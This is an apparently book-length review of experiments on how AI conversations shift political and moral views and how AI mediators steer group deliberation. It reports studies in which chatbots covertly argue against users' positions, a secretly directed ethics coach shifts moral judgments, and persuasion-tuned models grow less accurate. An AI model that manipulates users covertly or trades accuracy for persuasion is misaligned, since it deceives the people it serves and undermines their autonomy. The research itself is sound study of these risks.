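The experiments on moral advice mostly gave people a few sentences to read. Researchers who study politics have run much larger experiments with whole conversations, nearly all using the same basic design.

Suppose the issue is whether the law should protect digital minds. A participant rates her agreement from 0 to 100, chats by text with an AI model instructed to argue for protection, and then rates her agreement again. Other participants, chosen at random, either chat with an AI about something neutral or don't chat at all. If average agreement rises from 45 to 57 in the first group and from 45 to 47 in the second, the conversation's effect is 10 percentage points. The comparison removes changes that would have happened anyway, for example because people answer differently once they have thought about a question.

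An effect of 10 points is an average. Everyone might have moved by 10 points, or a fifth of people by 50 and the rest not at all, so it doesn't mean that 10% of people changed sides.

Much of this research follows a 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. People who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with an AI model that argued against it, and their belief was still lower two months later.

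### What makes a model persuasive

The largest study of political persuasion by AI appeared in *Science* in December 2025. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, had 76,977 UK adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by as much as 51%, and changing its instructions raised it by as much as 27%. The average gains were smaller:

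| Change to the model | Effect before (points) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion training, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Persuasion training, leading commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Ten times more computing power in the original training | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Information about the user | 8.5 | 0.4 |

The most successful training method used a second model that had learned from earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. With this method, a model small enough to run on a laptop was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

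The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, a bigger difference than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. A company can evidently make its adviser more persuasive through ordinary updates, without intending to.

Personalisation had surprisingly little effect. No method that Hackenburg and colleagues tried added more than one point, although an adviser could in theory swing a vote by choosing a different description for each panel member. The researchers gave the models a participant's opening opinion, a short explanation of it and, in some versions, nine facts such as age and party. Nobody has tested an adviser that knows someone from years of conversation.

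In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, talking with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from one. Argyle (2025) found little evidence that either interaction or tailoring improved on a single generic message. However, the difference in Hackenburg and colleagues' study was only about three points, which is easy to miss without a very large sample.

Facts seem to explain much of the models' success. Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight sets of instructions and found that telling models to supply facts and evidence worked best. Telling them to appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than simply telling them to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of 0.3 points, and differences in the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between experimental conditions.

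That is a correlation, but *Just the Facts* (2026), a follow-up to the 2024 conspiracy study, directly varied the content of the conversations. In one version, the model informed people without trying to persuade them. In another, it tried to persuade them without evidence or reasoning. The results indicate that facts drive the effect.

However, telling a model to use more facts doesn't always make it more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave the same instructions to four newer models and found no overall benefit. GPT-4.1's persuasive effect fell from 17 points to 13. Newer models may already use plenty of facts when simply asked to persuade, but this wouldn't explain why the instructions made GPT-4.1 less persuasive.

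### A contest with expert debaters

If the number of facts matters this much, a machine that writes instantly should have an advantage over people who have to type. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) tested AI models against several groups of human persuaders. The strongest group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers did not tell the people being persuaded whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

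| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human.

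During the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them. They could see how much each of their past conversations had changed someone's opinion and what the AI would have said in their place. Afterwards they used about 50% more checkable claims, but their average improvement of one point could have been due to chance. Measured within each experiment, the AI's lead fell from 6.0 points to 4.1. This is a larger drop than the table shows, because the table's 4.1 comes from a comparison within the coaching experiment, while its other leads use the AI's average across experiments.

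Hackenburg and colleagues then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' reply length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in 95 seconds. Under these limits, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points.

The AI's arguments were therefore no better, word for word, than those of very good human debaters. This is encouraging for a panel that deliberates over several weekends, because human experts can write long briefs in advance, and members can reread them, check the claims and come back the next day. A 14-minute live chat in which the debaters couldn't paste in prepared text gives the faster writer an unusually large advantage.

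But giving the panel more time also gives the AI more. Over a month it could write far more than any team of experts and answer all forty members at once. The members' reading time would then be scarce, and an adviser that took up most of it might again persuade them through volume.

The remedy depends on why volume persuades people, which the experiment can't show because it limited length and speed together. If quick, long replies leave people no time to think of objections, a slower pace should help. But opinions that people adopt without much thought usually fade sooner, and the AI's effects lasted at least as well as the humans' did, which is some evidence against this explanation. If the number of claims matters in itself, the panel would need to limit length, for instance by giving the AI and the human experts the same number of pages.

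More claims could also help because at least one is more likely to convince the listener. If each claim has a 5% chance of convincing a particular person, 12 claims have a 46% chance of including one that does, and 37 claims have an 85% chance. Alternatively, people may take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, which would mean they are judging the case partly by its length.

### More persuasive, less accurate

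Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues checked 466,769 of the models' claims with an AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals, and rated 81% as accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

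The listener still heard more accurate claims in total. With those instructions, GPT-4o made about 25 claims per conversation, roughly 15 accurate and 10 inaccurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, at most about eight accurate and two inaccurate. A panel member who talked with the more persuasive version would therefore hear about twice as many accurate claims and several times as many inaccurate ones.

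The falsehoods don't seem to be the reason people are persuaded. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. More likely, a model that tries to make as many claims as possible runs out of well-supported ones. The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy may therefore be avoidable. When Costello and colleagues told their model to use only accurate arguments against conspiracy theories, it was almost as persuasive as without that instruction.

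Developers would have to make that effort, because listeners can't be relied on to notice false claims. In the contest with human experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). People also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. A company that trained its adviser only on whether users were convinced would therefore get little warning that accuracy was falling.

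Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated that combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would shift views by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. In that case, 30% of the AI's claims would be inaccurate. Even accurate claims can mislead by omission, as one of the researchers told AIhub.

### Elections and campaign advertisements

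People may hold firmer opinions about presidential candidates than about most policies. In a 2025 study in *Nature*, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,000 Americans talk for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to AEI's *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, about four times the average effect of advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 elections.

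The effects were larger where opinions were probably less fixed. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs* reports average shifts of 10 points in candidate ratings before elections in Canada and Poland, and of 10 to 14 points in views on legalising psychedelics in a smaller American experiment. Most panel members would know less about digital minds than American voters knew about Trump.

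Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters* reports that in Lin and colleagues' study, the chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than the others in all three countries, even when instructed to be truthful. A moral adviser might similarly be less accurate when it argues for a position that has few good defenses in its training texts.

Chen, Kalla and Le compared chatbots with advertisements by measuring how many more people took the side they had heard argued. Support for college tuition for illegal immigrants rose by 20 percentage points after people talked with an AI and by 14 after they watched a campaign video. When the AI and the video argued against a higher minimum wage, opposition rose by 14 points after people talked with the AI and by an estimated 6 after they watched the video, which came from an earlier study. *A Framework to Assess the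 Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), which tested an older Claude model, had found no significant difference between the chatbot and a video.

Of the seven models Chen and colleagues tested, Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok models the least, though even Grok was more persuasive than the videos. So a panel's choice of company could affect how much its adviser changes people's views, even if every company's model argued for the same side. But the videos lasted only 30 to 60 seconds, while the chatbots typically wrote over 600 words, so the chatbots may have been more persuasive partly because people spent more time with them.

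These changes in opinion partly fade. In the *Science* study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the contest with human experts, participants rated the same issues again after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. Lin and colleagues also questioned voters again weeks later, and AEI describes the changes as durable. Effects that last for months are hard to explain as politeness to the researchers. A panel that votes on its last weekend would vote while most of the effect was still present.

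AI conversations also change behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that these conversations raised the share of people signing a real petition by more than ten percentage points. However, the methods that changed attitudes most were not those that changed behaviour most. In the contest with human experts, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with an AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking with a professional fundraiser, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

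### Whether the effects survive outside experiments

Participants in these studies agree to discuss an issue for pay, which few people do in ordinary life. Kalla (2026) tested persuasion under more natural conditions in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. For eight weeks, some of the 3,160 participants used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and a third group did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

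Eight weeks of covert persuasion by a chatbot moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while one openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these are shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. In a panel of forty, the covert chatbot would change less than half a vote on average, and the open conversation would change about eight. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations.

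The tenfold difference could arise because the policy seldom came up. If one participant in ten had a single covert conversation as effective as the open one, and the rest had none, the average effect would be 0.036. Or every covert argument could have been weak, perhaps because the chatbot had to fit it into an answer about something else. Fading probably explains only part of the gap. If the open conversation's effect faded as fast as GPT-4o's did in the *Science* study, it would still be about 0.13 to 0.15 after a month, roughly four times the covert effect.

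Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion*, points out that every campaign and intelligence agency can now use AI that out-persuades experts, but finds no evidence of such persuasion in the real world. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, expects that turning persuasive ability into real influence will be harder than the experiments suggest. According to PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy*, the difficulty of getting large numbers of people to talk with political chatbots substantially limits their impact.

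The lack of visible effects is weaker evidence than Kalla's experiment. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that campaigns were still experimenting with AI text messages before the 2026 US midterm elections. The effects of rival campaigns that both use AI might cancel out, and a shift of one point would be hard to see in an election result. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people* (2026) lists real cases of AI influence, including extremist groups that use AI to expand recruitment, but these cases don't show how effective that influence is.

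Kalla's results also confirm that openly persuasive conversations have large effects. The disagreement is mainly about how often people will have them.

### Which condition a moral adviser resembles

People who consult an adviser on a moral question start the conversation themselves, so the obstacle that protects voters from political chatbots largely disappears. The digital-minds panel's situation combines features of both of Kalla's persuasive conditions:

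| | Covert chatbot | Open conversation | Panel's adviser, if slanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent on the issue | Whenever it comes up | The whole conversation | Several weekends |
| User knows about the slant | No | Yes | No |
| Length of contact | Eight weeks | One conversation | Several weekends |

If the covert chatbot failed mainly because people rarely discussed the policy with it, the panel's adviser should influence people more as the open conversation did. The panel should be fairly safe if the chatbot failed because hidden persuasion is weak in itself.

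The first explanation seems more likely. Nothing in the other experiments suggests that persuasion works only when people know about it. *Just the Facts* found no detectable difference between people who knew beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds and people who didn't. Where knowing has had an effect, as with DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings about partisan bias, it made people more resistant. So hiding the slant should not make an adviser less persuasive when it has the panel's attention for whole weekends.

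Someone who mentions a moral worry to a chatbot while using it for everyday tasks is closer to the covert condition, and one such exchange will probably change little. A year of them might change more, but nobody has shown whether small effects accumulate or quickly fade. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues list repeated conversations as a subject for future research.

The open conversation may still overstate how much an adviser would change panel members' views. Most advisers are not instructed to defend one side, and a model that only leans towards a conclusion should move people less than one that argues for it throughout. Panel members also talk to one another and may hear from human experts, who can argue the other side. But members have asked for the adviser's help and may know little about the subject, and the AI's advantage over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less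 about the issue.

Researchers could test whether attention or openness made the difference by giving people a secretly slanted adviser and having them spend the whole conversation on one question. The experiment with the secretly slanted ethics coach is close to this design.

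## How much AI conversations change moral judgments

Psychologists had reasons to expect moral views to be harder to change than views on policies or candidates. Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that moral judgments come mostly from quick emotional reactions, and that people find reasons for them afterwards. If so, rebutting someone's reasons should not change the judgment. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, add that people suspect anyone who attacks their principles of having an agenda, and that many distrust moral advice from a machine with no feelings. But they also see reasons to expect the opposite, since a chatbot seems to have no agenda of its own and can apply one principle consistently from case to case.

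Suppose a panel member talks with a chatbot and then says that deleting a digital mind is as bad as killing a dog. She may be agreeing with the chatbot without having changed her mind. She is more likely to have changed it if she still holds this view a month later, applies it to a case the chatbot never raised, and acts on it against her own interests.

### A rule-based and an outcome-based chatbot

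Lyu and colleagues built two chatbots on GPT-4o. One based its reasoning on moral rules, such as never intentionally sacrificing an innocent person, and the other on what would produce the most well-being overall. In the first study, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, each person discussed all 20 with a randomly assigned chatbot and judged each dilemma right after discussing it. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone again.

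An ordinary test of this kind can't distinguish someone who accepts harm because it does more good from someone who doesn't mind harm. Lyu and colleagues therefore used process dissociation, a method that Conway and Gawronski applied to moral dilemmas in 2013. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act does more good than harm, so moral rules count against the act but its outcome favors it. In the other ten, a similar act does too little good to justify the harm, so both count against it.

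The method assumes that outcomes decide a person's answer with some probability U. When they don't, a rule against harm leads her to reject the act with probability D, and otherwise she accepts it. She therefore rejects the harmful act with these probabilities:

- Conflict dilemmas: (1 − U) × D
- No-conflict dilemmas: U + (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the first from the second gives U, her outcome score. Dividing the first by (1 − U) gives D, her rule score.

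For example, suppose two people each reject half of the harmful acts in the conflict dilemmas. One also rejects all ten acts in the no-conflict dilemmas, so her outcome score is 0.5 and her rule score is 1. The other rejects only five of those ten, so his outcome score is 0 and his rule score is 0.5. On an ordinary test, they would appear equally concerned with outcomes, but he ignores outcomes and is just less bothered by harm than she is.

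In the results below, one unit is about one standard deviation.

| Average score | Before | Right after discussion | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule score, rule-based chatbot | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Rule score, outcome-based chatbot | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Outcome score, rule-based chatbot | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Outcome score, outcome-based chatbot | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot raised the score for its own principle without significantly changing the other score. Right after the discussions, the gap between the two groups was *d* = 0.90 for rule scores and 0.98 for outcome scores. Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. A gap of 0.73 means about 77% of the people who talked with the outcome-based chatbot scored above the other group's average.

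Because Lyu and colleagues assigned the chatbots at random, the gaps are good evidence that the chatbots changed people's answers, even though the study had no group that talked to neither chatbot. It is less clear whether they changed people's principles, because the scores come from the same 20 dilemmas that people had discussed. Someone who copied the outcome-based chatbot's conclusion on every dilemma would get the highest possible outcome score without adopting any principle. People often follow moral advice that comes without reasons, so copying probably explains some of the immediate gap.

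Copying is less plausible as an explanation for the gap two weeks later, because people would have had to remember their answers to 20 dilemmas. But they had given those answers themselves, and some may have tried to stay consistent with them. Researchers could separate the two explanations by having people discuss ten of the dilemmas and then judge the other ten.

Lyu and colleagues also suggest that outcome-based thinking lasts longer, because only the rule score fell significantly over the two weeks. But the rule score fell by 0.23 and the outcome score by 0.16, and with about 60 people in each group, such a small difference is weak evidence for that claim.

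### From dilemmas to policies

The second study came closer to testing new cases. It assigned 274 Americans to discuss the dilemmas with one of the chatbots or to judge them alone. Everyone then rated 11 proposed policies, including the freedom to have an abortion, compulsory organ donation and the torture of terrorists. The chatbots had no instructions to discuss policies.

Lyu and colleagues predicted that people who had come to think more in terms of rules would see endorsing any new policy as morally risky. Consistent with this, they estimated that the rule-based chatbot, by raising rule scores, lowered agreement with ten of the 11 policies and willingness to vote for all 11, by 0.2 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. The outcome-based chatbot had no detectable effect through outcome scores, which they had also expected because people who care about outcomes still disagree about what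 a policy will do.

These are indirect effects, calculated by multiplying the chatbot's effect on rule scores by the difference in policy agreement associated with a one-unit higher rule score. For abortion freedom, the chatbot raised rule scores by 0.63, and the indirect effect on agreement was −0.52. This implies that people who scored one unit higher agreed with the policy about 0.8 points less.

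Random assignment supports only the first of the two numbers. Religious people, for instance, may have higher rule scores and also oppose abortion for reasons that a chatbot wouldn't affect, so raising someone's rule score might not change their view of abortion. Comparing the three groups' average support for each policy avoids this problem.

All 11 policies were also new, so opposition to them could reflect a general caution about change. Including some proposals to keep a current law would help show whether it does. If the prediction is right, an adviser could turn the panel against a new law on digital minds by discussing unrelated dilemmas in terms of rules.

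### The ethics coach and everyday wrongs

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng and colleagues used a secretly directed ethics coach in an experiment with 53 people in Hong Kong, whose average age was 23. Participants rated eight events involving ordinary misconduct, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After rating each event, they talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the event again.

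Participants discussed four of the events with the coach, which tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. For the other four, they talked with a neutral chatbot about topics such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all the events again.

| Average immorality rating | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coach argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
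| Coach argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral chatbot (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Ratings moved in the coach's direction, both up and down, but regression to the mean would have caused some of that movement without the coach. An unusually high rating is partly due to chance, such as the person being in a bad mood, so their next rating of the same event tends to be closer to the average. Suppose ratings average 5.5 and two ratings of the same event, made two weeks apart, have a correlation of 0.8. An initial rating of 7.5 would then fall to 7.1 on average, and one of 3.2 would rise to about 3.7. The neutral chatbot's row in the table would not show this drift, because it averages high and low ratings together.

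Teng and colleagues checked for this by splitting the neutral chatbot's events into those people had first rated above 5 and those first rated below 5. Ratings changed significantly during the five-minute conversation for the coach's events but not for comparable neutral ones. The difference was barely significant when the coach argued for leniency (*p* = 0.045), but the immediate effect appears to be real in both directions.

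The check is less reassuring about the following two weeks. High ratings of the neutral events fell significantly, while ratings that the coach had lowered held steady. Teng and colleagues take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted. But if the neutral ratings were falling towards the coached ones, the coach's effect was shrinking. The paper's claim that the effects grew stronger over two weeks is therefore doubtful, at least for leniency. There is better evidence that arguing for strictness had a lasting effect, since drift would not plausibly produce a rise of 1.5 points, but that evidence comes from only 26 people.

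Participants also rated how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved. These ratings moved slightly in the coach's direction at first, but the overall effect had disappeared two weeks later, except that ratings were higher when the coach had argued for strictness. The coach's instructions mentioned only immorality, so its influence may have been mostly limited to that question. But people can also think an act is worse without wanting a harsher punishment for it.

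### Whether participants knew what was happening

Participants rated the persuasive coach no more convincing than the neutral chatbot, and Teng and colleagues conclude that participants were unaware of the coach's influence. This is weak evidence, because the neutral chatbot talked about pets and had nothing to convince anyone of. People may have rated it highly just for being sensible or pleasant. Asking participants what they thought the coach was trying to do would have been a better test.

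Some participants may well have guessed what the study was testing, since they rated an event, discussed it and then rated it again straight away. Lyu and colleagues' participants could have guessed too, because they heard one kind of argument 20 times. Those who wanted to help the researchers might have changed their answers on purpose, but others might have resisted. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people in the UK, found that a chatbot is less persuasive when people know that it is meant to persuade them.

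Neither study included a chatbot that discussed the same cases without taking a side, which would have helped show how much of the change came from thinking about a case for longer. Even such a chatbot might not be neutral. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), 616 people had spoken conversations with GPT-4o about a contested social issue. Their views shifted in a consistent direction even when the model had no instructions to argue for a side, and the model was most persuasive when its assigned side matched that direction. An adviser may therefore move moral views even if nobody deliberately slanted it, and may argue more persuasively for some views than for others.

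### Smaller effects in larger studies

Larger studies have found much smaller changes in moral attitudes. Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, randomly assigned 2,877 Americans to either a short conversation in which GPT-4o argued for transgender rights or no conversation. The model tailored its arguments to each person's answers on a questionnaire about moral values, so it might stress equal treatment to someone who cared most about fairness.

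| Effect of the conversation | Right after | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards transgender people (0 to 100) | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Agreement with equal rights (index) | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Willingness to take supportive actions (index) | 0.23 | 0.04 |

These figures adjust for differences between the groups and for people who dropped out. None of the effects was statistically significant after a week, but only 1,155 people answered the second survey, so it could easily have missed a small effect. The estimated effect on agreement with equal rights had barely changed by then, while the effect on willingness to act had faded most.

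In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues compared an AI conversation about immigration with one about smartphones. Among 1,108 Americans, the immigration conversation reduced prejudice by *d* = 0.12 immediately afterwards, whereas Lyu and colleagues found gaps of 0.90 and more in their first study.

Part of this difference comes from the comparison groups. Lyu and colleagues compared two chatbots that argued for rival principles, whereas the larger studies compared an argument for one side with no argument on the issue. Lyu and colleagues also measured judgments about the exact dilemmas people had just discussed. Few people have settled opinions about such dilemmas, whereas most Americans had been hearing about immigration and transgender rights for years. Questions about merging or copying digital minds are closer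 to the unfamiliar dilemmas, so the larger effects that Lyu and colleagues found may be the better guide to them. If the panel's final recommendation depends on members' general attitudes to technology or suffering, the smaller effects may be the better guide.

### Effects on conduct

AI conversations can change what people do, but this doesn't always mean their moral views have changed. In the two experiments in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, 14,779 UK adults could sign real petitions, including one to end the suffering of mother pigs. The conversations raised the signing rate by 13 percentage points in the first experiment and by 20 in the second.

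The conversations changed attitudes mainly among people who had not already supported the petition, but increased signing mainly among those who had. Giving people facts, which works well for changing attitudes, was the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16 points, compared with 24 when the model could combine all the strategies. After talking with an adviser, a panel member may sign a petition for a cause she already cared about, or change her mind without signing.

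Evidence on charitable giving is similarly hard to interpret. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) ran two experiments with about 650 people each. Participants gave slightly more in response to appeals written by AI than to appeals written by people, but they were dividing only ten cents between themselves and six charities. They also read short posts rather than talking with the AI, so the experiments show that AI can write a good appeal, but not that it can change people's views of what they owe to others.

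### What remains after a month

Lyu et al., Teng et al. and Crabtree et al. did all their follow-ups within about two weeks, so their studies can't show whether changes in moral judgment last beyond a month. If the gaps in Lyu et al.'s study kept shrinking at the same rate, about 32% of the gap in rule scores and 53% of the gap in outcome scores would remain after a month. GPT-4o's effect on political views faded at a broadly similar rate over its first month.

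Fading probably slows over time, though. A steady monthly loss of that size would leave almost nothing by ten months, but Hackenburg and colleagues still found about a seventh of the AI's effect on policy views in their long follow-up.

An action may also have consequences that outlast the change of view that led to it. People who signed the petitions agreed to receive emails from the organisations that ran them, so those organisations could keep making their case after the conversation's effect had faded.

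## AI mediators in group deliberation

An AI adviser that works with a whole group can affect the group's conclusion without arguing for anything. It might write a statement of what the members agree on, chair their discussion, or polish the messages they send one another. In each role it mediates between people who would otherwise deal with each other directly, and its choices affect all of them at once.

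### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known system of this kind is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher of public debate. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on British political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Participants worked in groups of about five and never spoke to one another. Each question took about 15 minutes:

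1. Each person privately writes a paragraph giving an opinion and, usually, a reason for it.
2. A language model reads all the paragraphs and writes many candidate statements for the group.
3. Another model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, predicts from each person's paragraph how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The system holds a simulated election, with the predicted rankings as votes, and shows the group the most successful candidates.
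5. The members rank these candidates themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner.
6. Each member privately criticises the winner. The system uses the critiques to write and select revised statements, and the members vote again.
7. The members choose between the original winner and the revised one.

Suppose two of a group's five members want legal rights for digital minds, two want no protection, and one is undecided. The AI mediator writes a statement for each side and a compromise: "Developers should check for signs of suffering before deleting a system." Four members rank their own side's statement first and the compromise second, and the undecided member ranks the compromise first. The compromise then beats each of the other statements by three votes to two, although only one member ranks it first.

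The result depends on which compromise the model wrote. The winning statement leaned towards protection. If the model had instead written "The law should wait for better evidence of suffering", which leans away from protection, and the members had ranked it in the same places, it would have won by the same votes. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that a fair vote can still serve people badly if the candidate statements don't represent them. The original system prevented exact duplicates but did nothing else to ensure variety.

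### Less division, but larger majorities

In one experiment, a randomly chosen member of each of 75 groups acted as a human mediator, with some training and the promise of a bonus for every statement the group preferred. The groups preferred the AI's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The human mediators were amateurs, so skilled professionals might have done better.

Tessler and colleagues also measured "group agreement", the percentage of members on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other. It rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person switching from the minority to the majority raises it by 40 points, so the average gain is equivalent to one person switching in every five discussions. In the first of three sets of groups, the share of groups that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

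Agreement did not change among people who only read and rated each other's opinions, so the group statements seem to have brought people closer together. In an exploratory analysis, groups converged similarly when a human mediator's statement won, so the effect may come from mediation in general rather than from AI specifically.

Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Tessler and colleagues placed each text on a scale from disagreement to agreement, and estimated that the first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29, equal to their share. The weight rose to 0.36 after the critiques. Yet the majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, and the minority in only 20% to 26%. So a minority can get more than its share of weight in a statement and still shrink. The scale shows which side a statement leans towards, but not whether it includes the minority's reasons.

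The machine then mediated a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. On five of nine questions, there was some evidence that opinion moved in the same direction across the groups. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Separate groups may have been reaching the same considered view, but the shared mediator could also have caused the shift.

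Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups moved further towards a position when more of their statements leaned that way, and found no significant relationship. This is somewhat reassuring, but the estimate was positive (0.11, with a margin of error of about 0.14), so the data can't rule out a moderate effect. The check would also miss the influence of a statement that sat in the middle of the scale but contained one very persuasive argument. Giving some of the groups a different mediator would have been a better test.

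### Approval in place of argument

Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the Habermas Machine is designed to find text that people will approve of, whereas deliberation should let them reconsider what to approve of. Participants write twice and rate twice, always alone, so they cannot ask one another what they meant or tell one another that an argument fails.

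The design also treats a discussion that ends in clear disagreement as a failure. According to Palomo Hernández, this misreads Habermas, who thought people should be open to agreement but did not make it the goal, and wanted every result to remain open to challenge. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes a similar argument by Volpe that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together.

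Palomo Hernández adds that a language model wrote the questions from the designers' examples, and that the designers then removed any they thought might provoke offensive comments. This criticism is weaker because, as Palomo Hernández concedes, the machine would work just as well on questions that participants chose.

In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues describe the machine's statements as proposals that people can criticise, revise or reject. A statement can also record a group's disagreements, giving the group an agenda for its next discussion. Writing in private frees people from the pressure to please others, but Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that it also takes away a chance to build trust and empathy. They also acknowledge that optimising for endorsement might produce short, bland statements in large groups, that it is already hard to check whether a statement reflects 1,000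 opinions, and that some participants might misstate their views to sway the result in their favour.

The experiment in which people read each other's opinions doesn't settle this dispute, because those people couldn't reply to one another either. Testing the objection would require comparing the AI mediator with people arguing directly with one another.

The objection matters most when one person notices something the others have missed. Suppose one member of five realises that a law giving votes to digital minds would also give votes to a million copies made overnight. In a conversation, she could press the point until somebody answered it. When an AI system mediates, her point gets into the statement only if the system predicts that the other four will favour a version containing it. She can raise it again in her critique, but the others see only what the system writes in response, not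 the critique itself.

### Dividing real money

An AI facilitator that chairs a live discussion at least lets people talk to each other. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people helped divide $7,200 among nine charities. In each of three rounds, groups of three considered three charities. Each member privately divided a budget among the charities, discussed the allocation with the others by text for five minutes, and then privately divided the budget again. Groups whose members' final allocations were more similar had more influence on the real donations.

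In the larger of two studies, each of 225 groups had one round without a facilitator and two rounds facilitated by different versions of Google's Gemini. One version summarised the discussion. The other asked questions when it detected a problem, such as members agreeing without giving reasons. Neither significantly raised agreement, which had little room to improve because the median group already scored 91 out of 100 after its first discussion.

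The facilitators seemed to change where the money went. Members gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less of the budget with the questioning facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one, than in rounds without a facilitator. The average charity in a round got 33% of the budget, so the larger drop was about a sixth of a typical share.

The transcripts suggest an explanation. Facilitators often restated members' proposals, including unusual ones. If one member casually suggests giving a charity 10% and the facilitator lists this with the other proposals, it becomes a formal option and a starting point for other members' figures. A facilitator could have this effect while reporting everything accurately.

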